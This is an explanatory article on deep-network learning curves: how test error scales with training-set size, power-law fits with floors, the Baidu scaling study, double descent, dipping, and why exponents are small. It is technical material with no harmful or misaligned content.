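# Learning curves of deep networks: how test error changes with the amount of training data, and what a plateau means

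## What is a learning curve and how is it measured?

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. A deep network has many layers. Training starts the weights at random values and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs roughly match a collection of examples, such as photographs with their correct labels or passages of text with their next word. This collection is the training set. Its size, n, is counted in examples or in tokens (words and fragments of words). Some papers write m, D or P instead of n.

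A learning curve plots a network's test error against n, the number of training examples. Test error is the share of examples the network gets wrong in a held-out test set, which researchers draw from the same source as the training data and set aside before training. They use separate examples because a network can score well on its training set by memorising it. For deep networks, test error usually falls slowly and regularly over a wide range of n, but it sometimes stops falling. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where more data brings little or no measurable improvement. Examples cost money to collect and label, and the curve helps researchers estimate how much another batch would reduce the error.

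Counting mistakes is a coarse way to score a classifier. Most classifiers output a probability for every possible answer, and cross-entropy loss is based on the probability p given to the correct one. The penalty on one example is −ln(p), which is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The average penalty over the test set is the test loss. A network that guesses blindly among 1,000 categories gives each a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss is 6.9. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a large study from the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found that image classifiers stayed at about that loss when they had fewer than roughly 25 training images per category.

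Even a perfect predictor can have a test loss above zero. The best forecast for a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, and its loss is 0.69 no matter how many tosses the forecaster has seen. The error that no predictor could avoid, given the inputs and labels, is called the irreducible error, or Bayes error.

### Training-set size and training time

People often also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against the time spent training one network. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call that plot a training curve. They trace the broader idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 recorded how many repetitions a person needed to memorise lists of meaningless syllables. A training curve resembles his experiment because the network goes over the same material repeatedly. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making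 in Supervised Machine Learning*, explain that the distinction matters because n stays fixed along a training curve, which shows how much the network can learn from a constant number of examples. Each point on a learning curve comes from a separate training run, and each larger training set normally holds information that the smaller ones lacked.

The distinction between training curves and learning curves is less clear for language models, because developers commonly pass through the text only once. The number of training steps times the number of tokens per step then equals n, so the two curves have the same horizontal axis. But a point on a training curve comes from a run still in progress, while a point on a learning curve comes from a run planned to end at that amount of data.

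Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, also describes the scaling law, which treats loss as a function of network size, data and computation together. He points out that calling a curve exponential or a power law is meaningless without naming the quantity on its horizontal axis. From here on, "learning curve" means test error plotted against the amount of training data, n.

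### The power law with a floor

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on how performance changes with scale and found that 45 of them used a power law. For a learning curve the usual form is

E(n) = c + a·n^(−β)

E(n) is the test error at training set size n. The floor c is the error that the curve approaches as n grows without limit, a sets the scale, and the exponent β sets the steepness. The floor is specific to each curve and can be well above the irreducible error, for instance when the network is too small for the task.

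Each doubling of n multiplies the error above the floor by 2^(−β), whatever the starting size. With β = 0.3, about 81% of that error remains after a doubling. Halving it takes 2^(1/β) times the data, which is about 10 times for β = 0.3. Smaller exponents require far more data. For networks that predict the next word, Hestness and colleagues measured β = 0.0656, at which halving the error above the floor takes about 39,000 times the data.

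| Exponent β | Error above the floor left after one doubling | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 81% | 10 times |
| 0.0656 | 96% | 39,000 times |

Researchers usually draw these curves on log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. If c is zero, taking logarithms gives log E = log a − β·log n, a straight line with slope −β. A linear axis for n crowds the small training sets together and can make slow but real progress look like a flat line.

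When test error has a floor c, so that E = c + a·n^(−β), its log-log plot against the number of training examples n flattens as n grows. With c = 0.05, a = 1 and β = 0.3, the error is 17.6% at 1,000 examples, 8.2% at 100,000 and 6.6% at a million. The steepness of the plot at any point is β·(E − c)/E, which drops from 0.21 to 0.07 across this range although β stays at 0.3. A straight line fitted to these points therefore underestimates β. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can understate β by more than a factor of two in practice. But a handful of measurements may not be enough to estimate the floor well. When Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) refitted a curve to resampled measurements of one network in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, the estimated floor varied widely from fit to fit.

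The formula was in practical use by 1993, when Cortes, Jackel and colleagues used it in *Learning Curves* to compare classifiers without training every candidate on all the data. The group, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had 60,000 handwritten digits and a new network that would need three weeks to train on them. Training the candidates on a small subset and keeping the best one is risky because learning curves can cross. In the paper's illustration, the classifier that is best at 10,000 examples falls behind above 15,000.

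Cortes and colleagues measured both test error and training error at several moderate training set sizes and extrapolated. Test error falls towards the floor c as the training set size n grows. Training error rises towards the same floor, because a fixed network finds a larger set harder to fit. If both approach at the same rate, then test error is c + a·n^(−β) and training error is c − a·n^(−β). Their sum is 2c, which gives the floor. Their difference is 2a·n^(−β), a straight line on log-log axes, which gives a and β. From three measured sizes, they predicted that the new network's test error on the full database would be less than half the old network's, and the full run agreed well with the prediction. The method needs a network that cannot fit its training set perfectly. Many deep networks now can, and when training error is zero at every size, the sum and the difference both equal the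 test error, so the floor can no longer be separated out.

### Noise, bias and variance

An older piece of statistics helps to explain why some error shrinks with data and some does not. Suppose a network predicts a number. Fix one input, and imagine training many networks, each on its own random draw of n examples. Write f for one network's prediction at that input, f̄ for the average prediction over all the networks, y for an observed outcome and ȳ for the average outcome. Then

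mean of (y − f)² = mean of (y − ȳ)² + (ȳ − f̄)² + mean of (f − f̄)²

or, in words, expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance. Noise is the scatter in the outcomes themselves. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the average outcome. Variance is the scatter of the individual networks around their own average.

Suppose the outcome at this input is 9 or 11 with equal chance, so that ȳ = 10 and the noise is 1. Four networks predict 11, 12, 12 and 13. Their average is 12, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. Their variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The expected squared error is therefore 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 5.5, and averaging the squared error over every pairing of prediction and outcome gives the same figure. Using the average prediction of 12 every time, which is called ensembling, lowers the error to 5 because it removes the variance and leaves the noise and bias unchanged.

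Networks make different predictions for two main reasons. Data variance comes from which examples are in the training set. Initialisation variance comes from the random starting weights, which make two networks differ even when trained on identical data.

Hoiem and colleagues describe the simplest model, in which noise and bias stay constant and variance equals σ²/n for a constant σ². Squared error then follows a power law with β = 1 and a floor of noise plus bias². Deep networks mostly improve far more slowly. The simple model omits, for example, that a flexible network's average prediction also improves with more data, so its bias changes with n too.

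Measuring bias and variance separately takes several networks trained on separate data. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in half and trained a network on each half. They did this for three random splits, training six networks in all. They estimated the variance from the disagreement within each pair and subtracted it from the test loss to get the bias. Because they compared predictions with the actual labels, their bias term also includes the noise.

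The three-way sum of bias, variance and noise holds for squared error. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that classification losses do not split as neatly, but still treats bias and variance as useful indicators for them. For cross-entropy, Yang and colleagues use a substitute decomposition. They compute the "average prediction" by averaging the log-probabilities and converting the result back to probabilities that add up to one.

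### The measuring protocol

Hestness and colleagues shuffled the full training set so that every subset would resemble the whole. They then cut it into subsets that roughly doubled in size, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data, with the largest a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. They tested every network on the same set of examples, none of which appeared in any subset. The experiments would have taken roughly 50 years on a single graphics processor.

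The held-out set has to be large because the effects are small. If a network gets 5% of 10,000 test examples wrong, the random choice of examples alone gives that error rate a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. With β = 0.0656 and no floor, doubling the training data would lower a 5% error by about the same amount. Using the same test set at every training size helps, because an unusually hard set of examples then raises the whole curve and has little effect on its slope.

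A single run at each size is also an unreliable measurement, because another draw of examples or another random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training) would give a different error. Cortes and colleagues used 10 to 20 draws per size for their small networks. Hestness and colleagues, whose runs needed far more computation, took the median over several seeds in their translation experiments. To measure the error at a quarter of their data, Hoiem and colleagues trained four networks, one on each quarter. Repeated draws become less informative as the subsets grow, because large subsets overlap heavily and there is only one way to draw the full set.

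Doubling n at each step takes fewer training runs but can miss details of the curve. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves for mostly classical methods on tabular data, increases n by only about 9% at a time and averages over 25 splits per dataset to catch bumps that coarser curves don't show.

Many measurements go wrong in tuning, the search for good hyperparameters. These are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The best values can depend strongly on n, so Viering and Loog recommend repeating the search for every training set. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much searching is enough, using language models with 4 to 34 million weights. With 4 hyperparameter configurations at each scale, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they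 could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models were the hardest to tune. In runs where the amount of data grew with the model, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Equal tuning effort at every scale therefore tends to leave the small end of a learning curve too high, which makes the curve look steeper than it is.

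Skipping the search for good settings can even create a plateau. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students ran one protocol with fixed settings on tables of business and scientific data. One method was Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes its coefficients towards zero. With few training examples, the fixed penalty set every coefficient to zero, so the model predicted the average for every case and its error did not change as data grew.

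In the same study, the fitted exponent β varied by about 14% between students even with the random seed fixed, because the protocol let them handle details such as missing values in their own way. The students used classical methods on small datasets, so the figure for deep networks may differ. But Li and colleagues found that most scaling papers under-report details needed to reproduce their results, so a difference of about a tenth between two papers' exponents is weak evidence of a real difference.

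The search for the best configuration needs its own held-out data, because reporting the lowest test error among the configurations makes the result look slightly too good. Careful studies therefore choose the configuration on a separate validation set and then measure its error on the test set. Hestness and colleagues did this for translation, but elsewhere they reported errors on the validation set they had used in the search.

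### One network or the best network at each size

A fixed-network curve keeps the architecture and the number of weights constant while the number of training examples, n, grows. A network of fixed size has limited capacity, meaning it can represent and learn only functions up to a certain complexity. Its interpolation threshold is the largest n at which it can still fit all its training examples. A composite curve instead shows the test error of the best network at each n, chosen from all the sizes the researchers tried.

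Suppose a small network trained on n examples has test error 0.20 + 8·n^(−0.5), and a large one has 0.10 + 20·n^(−0.5). At 10,000 examples the small network is slightly better, with 28% error against 30%. They tie at 14,400 examples, and at a million the large network is much better, with 12% against 21%. The composite curve follows the small network up to 14,400 examples and the large one after that. It would keep falling if there were a still larger network to use next.

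Hestness and colleagues plotted both curves for translation from German to English. The errors of two fixed networks, with 17 million and 48 million weights, followed power laws, each with a floor, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. The composite curve had a much smaller exponent, about 0.128, but stayed close to a straight line over a longer range of training set sizes, because a bigger network replaced each smaller one when the smaller one's error began to level off.

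## What shape do measured learning curves have?

Hestness and colleagues measured the composite curve for translation in 2017, along with curves for language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In every field, the error of the best network followed a nearly straight line on log-log axes once the training set was large enough. The slope differed a great deal between fields but very little between networks within a field.

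### The Baidu measurements

Hestness and colleagues began with network designs that were among the best in each field at the time. They switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because it limits what a network of a given size can fit. On the smallest subset of the data, they trained versions of a design with different numbers of layers and weights and kept the one with the lowest error. For each larger subset, they projected the best size from the previous subset, trained a range of candidates and again kept the best. In most cases they also searched over the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples the network processes before each weight update. The image classifiers they tried had between 89,000 and 121 million weights.

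The size of the best network grew more slowly than the training set. When the training set doubled, the best network had about 1.5 times as many weights for image classification and about 1.6 times as many for next-word prediction.

| Task | Largest training set | Error measure | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | 4.5 million sentence pairs | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
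| Predicting the next word | 40% of a billion-word collection | cross-entropy loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 4% of the same collection | cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Classifying images | 800 per category | first choice wrong (top-1) | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Classifying images | 800 per category | right answer not in first five (top-5) | 0.488 | 4 times |
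| Classifying images | 800 per category | cross-entropy loss | 0.350 | 7 times |
| Transcribing speech | 11,940 hours | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |

The last column assumes that the error has no floor, as the fits for these composite curves did. Every exponent in the table is smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that researchers expected from older theory.

Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down but left its slope almost unchanged. For predicting the next word, the Baidu group compared three designs of recurrent network, a type that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They tested LSTMs with two layers, LSTMs with four layers, and recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones, but all three designs improved with extra data at nearly the same rate.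 In speech recognition, two systems with different designs had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, had a similarly small effect on the slope. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all the weights, while Adam adjusts the step size for each weight. For predicting the next character, Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5%, but the exponent was 0.0936 with SGD and 0.0954 with Adam.

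If competing designs have parallel curves, the design with the lowest error on a small subset will also have the lowest error on the full data. Researchers can then save computation by comparing designs on the subset, as Hestness and colleagues recommended. Cortes and colleagues warned that learning curves can cross, but their warning concerns models of fixed size, and in a composite curve the network grows with the data.

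The lines are straight partly because of how the models were tuned. When the word and character models drifted above the line at 10% and 2% of the text collection, the group took this as a sign of poor tuning and searched harder for good settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The extra search was reasonable, since large networks are hard to tune on large training sets, but it means that points off the line got more tuning than points on it.

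The exponent also depends on how researchers count errors. The table's three image rows describe the same task, but their exponents range from 0.309 to 0.488. At the measured exponents, a 32-fold increase in data, from 25 to 800 images per category, would cut top-1 error to 34% of its starting value and top-5 error to 18%. An exponent for top-5 error in one paper is therefore not comparable with an exponent for top-1 error in another, and a difference between two tasks' exponents can come partly from how each field measures error.

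### Three regions

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the small data region, the curve is flat at a high error because the network has too few examples to do better than guessing, as with the image classifiers that had fewer than about 25 images per category. In the power-law region, error falls as a power of the number of examples, so the log-log plot is straight. In the irreducible error region, the curve flattens again as error approaches a minimum that more data cannot lower.

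They saw the third region of their well-known sketch of a learning curve, where the curve flattens, only on toy problems. On the real tasks, the best network was still improving at the largest training sets they could use, although some of their small speech networks of fixed size stopped improving. They expected the third region to appear on real tasks too, but their measurements didn't extend that far.

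The first region can also extend to larger training sets. Networks with badly chosen settings or starting weights sometimes did no better than guessing, even with enough data for a well-tuned network to learn from.

### What later work confirmed and changed

In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about optimisers on a model small enough to tune thoroughly, a single layer that chose among 128 classes. A fixed "teacher" of the same form produced the training labels. Every step used fresh examples, so the number of steps was proportional to n. Within a single training run, SGD's loss fell as a clean power law with an exponent of about one third, while no single exponent described Adam's loss.

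The difference disappeared when they looked at the learning curve instead of the training curve. For each n, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the lowest loss. The exponent was 0.341 for both SGD and Adam, and the curves for seven optimisers were all consistent with an exponent of one third. This supports the Baidu result, at least in a toy model. The best learning rate for Adam fell as n grew, so using one fixed learning rate would have distorted its curve.

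Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimiser can change an exponent, but theirs describes how loss falls with the number of weights, not with n. They used random-feature regression, in which the first layer of a network keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer learns. On data with statistics similar to those of natural language, the exponent was about 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with the natural gradient, which needs more computation because it corrects each step for the shape of the problem. They left open whether large language models behave the same way.

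The claim about architecture has a clearer exception in neural force fields, which are networks that predict the forces on atoms. Some of these networks are equivariant, meaning that rotating the molecule automatically rotates the predicted forces in the same way. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh in which building in this symmetry changed the exponents for data, model size and computation. Hestness and colleagues, who compared general-purpose designs, wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent, but building knowledge of the task into the network seems to be one way to change it.

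Estimates of the small exponents for language have also risen. Lee and colleagues report exponents close to one third for open-source language models and for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained in 2022. That is about five times the Baidu figure for words. One likely reason is that the Chinchilla formula includes a term for the floor, the irreducible part of the loss on text, and the Baidu fits did not.

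If the true exponent is one third and 80% of the loss at the largest training set is irreducible, the slope of the log-log plot at that point is one third of 20%, or 0.067, almost exactly the Baidu figure. With 400 times less data, the same curve would have a slope of 0.22. But the curves for the Baidu word models stayed close to a straight line over a 400-fold range of data, so irreducible loss probably explains only part of the difference.

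### Why more data can raise the error

The power law always falls as n grows, but some measured curves rise for a while, so that a network trained on more examples does worse than the same network trained on fewer. When the error falls, climbs to a peak and then falls again, researchers call the pattern sample-wise double descent, or peaking. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, where the network can only just fit all its training examples.

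Linear regression shows how this happens. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyses a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The correct answers come from a true set of weights, plus random noise. Fitting n examples exactly means solving n equations with d unknowns, so the interpolation threshold is at n = d.

When n is smaller than d, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, reduces the training error step by step, and ends at the solution with the smallest weights. Each example adds information about one more direction in the space of possible inputs. In directions that no example has covered, the weights stay at zero. More examples leave fewer such directions, which lowers the error.

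The model also fits the noise in the answers, which adds more and more test error as n approaches d. By then the earlier examples cover almost every direction, so a new example is mostly a mixture of old ones, with only a small component in a new direction. Suppose this component is 0.01 and noise has shifted the example's answer by 0.1. To fit the answer exactly, the model has to change its weight in the new direction by 0.1/0.01 = 10. A typical test input has a much larger component in that direction, perhaps 1, so the prediction for it shifts by 10.

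When n is larger than d, the model can no longer fit every example. Its fit is a compromise among them, and the noise in different examples partly cancels out. More of the noise cancels as n grows.

Nakkiran gives approximate formulas for the excess error, which is the test error above the irreducible error. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, and let the squares of the true weights add up to 1. For large d,

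excess error ≈ (1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n) when n is below d

excess error ≈ σ²·d/(n − d) when n is above d

The term 1 − n/d comes from the directions the model has not learned, and the terms with σ² come from the noise it has fitted. The table gives the values for a model with 1,000 weights and σ² = 0.01. Its last column shows the excess error when training includes a well-chosen penalty on large weights.

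| Examples n | Not yet learned | Fitted noise | Excess error | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The excess error rises about fivefold between 900 and 990 examples, even though the model has learned more about the true weights. The excess error is lower at 1,100 examples than at any point before the peak.

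The linear model in the table can eventually learn the task perfectly because it has the right form, but a model that is too simple for its task keeps some error however much data it gets. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes this for random-feature regression with a fixed number of trained weights. As n grows, the test error at first matches that of an infinitely large network. It then peaks when n equals the number of weights, and later levels off at the error that remains because the network can't represent the target exactly.

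### How a penalty or early stopping removes the peak

The peak comes from very large weights that fit noise, so keeping the weights small should reduce it. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty to the training error, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, moving a weight by 10 to fit one noisy answer would add 100λ to the total that training minimizes. Leaving the answer slightly wrong adds less to that total, so training does that instead.

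*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best λ removes the peak in this setting, so that expected test error never rises as n grows, whatever the number of weights, the noise level or the true weights. The best λ is d·σ² divided by the sum of the squared true weights, which is 10 in the example, and it is the same at every n. Tuned penalties also gave steadily improving results in the paper's experiments with convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. But the proof assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions. The paper also gives a counterexample in which more data can hurt even with the best ridge penalty, using another kind of input and noise that depends on the input.

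Early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits its examples completely, works for a related reason. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, showed that a linear model learns each direction at a speed proportional to v, which measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. After training time t, in suitable units, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of what it can learn from the examples about that direction, and the noise it has picked up there is proportional to (1 − e^(−vt))²/v.

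At t = 5, the model has learned over 99% of a well-covered direction with v = 1 but only 5% of a barely covered one with v = 0.01. The barely covered direction's share of the noise is 0.24σ² at that point and rises to 100σ² if training continues to the end. Stopping early therefore keeps most of the useful learning and avoids most of the noise. Close to n = d, many directions have very small v, so training for too long does the most harm there. With far fewer examples than weights, a direction usually either has no coverage and doesn't change, or has enough coverage to keep its noise small.

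### Double descent in deep networks

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) defines a deep network's interpolation threshold as the largest number of training examples, n, at which the training procedure still reaches a training error close to zero. The threshold therefore depends on the whole training procedure, not just the number of weights. Training for longer raises it. Wrong labels lower it because they are harder to fit. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, also lowers it.

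Nakkiran et al. (2019) trained Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to translate from German to English. They trained networks of many sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples. Very small and very large networks did better with more data, but some of the networks in between did worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000. Extra data generally lowered the error, but it also increased the network size needed to fit the whole training set. Some networks that could comfortably fit 4,000 examples could only just fit 18,000, and test error peaks at that point.

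The two effects can also cancel, producing a plateau. In experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of the labels with wrong ones. For a range of network sizes, training on four times as many images did not improve test error. Larger networks in the same experiment still gained from the extra images, so the plateau was not the irreducible error. It depended on training to completion with a network whose capacity roughly matched n.

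Wrong labels make the peak higher. Without them it is often small and, according to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same experiments, easy to miss. Some peaks appeared without added label noise, including those in the translation experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that label noise matters mainly because it makes the task harder for the network to represent, and that other kinds of mismatch between network and task have the same effect.

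They never saw more data hurt a network when they stopped training at the best moment, although they knew of no reason it couldn't happen. Early stopping may also explain why the large scaling studies show smooth curves. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that early stopping and similar practices make double descent unlikely, and suggests that this is why it is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers.

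The Baidu study fits this account, even though it used no weight decay. In the translation experiments, Hestness and colleagues selected networks by the lowest validation error in each run, which has much the same effect as early stopping. They also searched for the best network size at every n, and would have passed over a network at its peak because a larger or smaller one had lower error. These choices would have hidden most peaks that existed.

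It is still uncertain how closely the linear account applies to deep networks. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that mathematicians have rigorously characterised the peak for linear regression, random features and similar models, but that there is still no complete theory.

### Curves that get worse and do not recover

A learning curve can also reach its lowest error at some finite n and then get worse for good, which is called dipping. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) credits the discovery to Loog and Duin in 2012. Duin had reported peaking earlier, in 1995, for a linear classifier. Dipping requires that the model cannot represent the best possible answer and that training minimises a different quantity from the one used for scoring, for example squared error in training and the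 number of mistakes in testing. Extra data then brings the model closer to the one that minimises squared error, which may make more mistakes than a model trained on less data.

Loog and colleagues proved that error can rise with more training data even in linear models that have far fewer weights than examples and are scored on the same loss that training minimised. For any training-set size, they could construct a data source for which the expected error still rises beyond that size.

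Their proof uses rare examples that lie far from all the others. Suppose a model fits a straight line through the origin. Almost every example has x = 1 and y = 1, but one in 10,000 has x = 10 and y = 0. Without the outlier, the fitted slope is 1. One outlier lowers it to 0.08 in a training set of 10 and to 0.50 in a set of 100. The outlier changes the slope less in the larger set, but the larger set is about ten times as likely to contain one. The expected squared error rises from 0.0108 at 10 examples to 0.0124 at 100, and then falls again. Moving the outlier further away shifts the rise to larger training sets.

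### How common are irregular curves?

Yan and colleagues built their database, LCDB 1.1, partly to find out how often error rises with more data outside constructed examples. It covers 32 learning methods on 265 datasets and took 800,000 hours of processor time. Most of their analysis uses 72 of the datasets, chosen to exclude very easy problems. For each curve, they compared every pair of training-set sizes, took the largest increase in error, and counted it only if it passed a statistical test that allows for the number of pairs. They also tested for curves that break the usual pattern of diminishing returns, for instance by staying flat and then suddenly dropping.

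About 14.9% of the curves failed at least one of the two tests. About 9.9% rose significantly at some point, and 11.5% broke the pattern of diminishing returns. By the study's definitions, 5.0% had a peak and 6.1% had a dip. In an earlier version of the database, which had a quarter as many training-set sizes, the large majority of curves appeared well behaved.

The tests could flag up to 5% of regular curves by chance, so noise alone might produce the overall share of peaks. But the irregular curves were concentrated in a few methods, which noise would not cause. The shares below are for all 265 datasets and combine both kinds of failure.

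| Method | Irregular curves | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (combines many decision trees) | 1.5% | |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 3.0% | |
| RealMLP (a neural network with carefully chosen defaults) | 5.3% | |
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 27.9% | peaks and sudden drops |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | peaks |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | dips |
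| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 74.3% | sudden drops |

Linear discriminant analysis draws a straight boundary between classes and is closely related to linear regression. Its peak appeared where n was about equal to the number of input features, as the theory of double descent predicts. The ridge classifier also peaked, despite its penalty, because the penalty's strength was fixed and not tuned. Rescaling every input to between 0 and 1 removed almost all of its peaks.

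Two neural networks, the multilayer perceptron and TabNet, had many irregular curves, apparently mostly because of unsuitable settings. Standardising the inputs, so that each has the same average and spread, removed most of the multilayer perceptron's irregularities. Some of its peaks came from an interaction between the batch size and the training set size. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings suit large datasets and work badly on small ones. They ran every method with default settings, so it is unclear whether the irregularities would remain after proper tuning.

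Some of the dips may also be peaks. The study records a dip whenever the error at the largest training set is significantly higher than at some smaller one, and the error might have fallen again with more data.

Irregular curves are hard to extrapolate. When Yan and colleagues fitted power laws to their curves, the typical fitting error was more than ten times as large for curves that rose at some point as for curves that never did. But in Ding's study of classical methods on 18 tabular datasets, a power law with a floor explained more than 80% of the variation in 77.7% of 1,648 fitted curves. Most of the poor fits came from two linear methods with fixed penalties.

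## Why does error fall as a power law, and what sets its steepness?

Hestness and colleagues measured the error of the best network at each training-set size and found exponents from 0.07 to 0.49. Classical statistics suggests larger values, because it treats a model as a fixed number of unknown quantities that each new example helps to estimate.

The simplest case is estimating a coin's unknown chance of heads. After n tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically misses one half by about 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000, so the error falls with β = 0.5. The excess cross-entropy loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, falls faster because it is roughly proportional to the square of the miss when the miss is small. It is about 1/(2n), a power law with β = 1.

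Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that almost any model with a fixed number of weights behaves like the coin once it has many more examples than weights. The exponent is then 0.5 or 1, depending on how errors are scored. Fixed networks eventually approach their error floors as 1/n, but a β of 0.3 or 0.1 over a wide range of n needs another explanation. Hutter conjectured that small exponents require data of unlimited complexity, which no model with a finite number of weights could capture completely.

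With such data there is always something left to learn. Researchers disagree about what that is. It could be finer detail, rarer items or longer-range connections in text. Some think the small exponent for language models comes mainly from the way networks train.

### Distance to the nearest example

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from the geometry of the data. A small colour photograph may consist of 3,072 numbers, but most combinations of 3,072 numbers look nothing like a photograph. In the extreme case of photographs of a mug on a turntable, the angle of the turntable alone determines the picture, so all the photographs lie along a single curve. The intrinsic dimension of the data, d, is the number of independent ways they vary. For the mug, d is 1, or 2 if a lamp also moves up and down.

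Suppose n training examples are evenly spaced in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Each example accounts for a small cube of volume 1/n, with sides of length n^(−1/d). The distance from a new input to the nearest example therefore shrinks as n^(−1/d). With 100 examples, the spacing is 0.01 along a line, 0.1 in a square and 0.63 in a ten-dimensional cube.

The link from distance to error takes three steps:

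1. Suppose the network fits every training example exactly. At the training example nearest to a new input, the network's output is then equal to the correct answer.
2. Let r be the distance from that example to the new input. If the correct answer never changes faster than K₁ per unit of distance, it changes by at most K₁·r on the way. If the network's output never changes faster than K₂, it changes by at most K₂·r.
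3. The output and the correct answer can therefore differ by at most (K₁ + K₂)·r at the new input. Since r shrinks as n^(−1/d), the loss falls at least that fast.

This is an upper limit, and the loss usually falls faster. Loss is zero at the training example and cannot go below zero, so a smooth loss grows from there as r² or a higher power of r. If the network also gets the slope of the correct function right near each example, its output error grows as r² and its squared error as r⁴. In general, a loss that grows as r^k falls as n^(−k/d), so β = k/d. Bahri and colleagues expect k to be at least 2, and generally 4 or more when the network is a good piecewise linear approximation of the correct function.

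With d = 10 and k = 4, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples reduces the spacing from 0.50 to 0.25. Halving the spacing divides the loss by 2⁴ = 16, which corresponds to β = 0.4. The table shows how quickly the amount of data needed grows with d.

| Intrinsic dimension d | Data needed to halve the distance | β if k = 4 | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 1 | 2 times |
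| 8 | 256 times | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion times | 0.1 | 1,024 times |

The derivation assumes that training and test inputs come from the same d-dimensional surface and that the correct answer varies smoothly over it. It also assumes that the labels contain no noise, and that the network has far more weights than examples and stays smooth between the examples as n grows. Category labels don't fit the smoothness assumption well, because the correct answer jumps at the boundary between categories.

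Bahri and colleagues first tested the formula where they could control d. A "teacher" network with random weights labelled random inputs with 2 to 9 dimensions, and larger "student" networks learned from those labels. The exponents closely matched 4/d, which is 2 for two dimensions and 0.44 for nine.

They then trained networks on five standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, and estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. For these datasets, they described the relationship with 4/d as "less clear". The formula therefore works on data built to satisfy its assumptions, but these experiments do not confirm it for real images.

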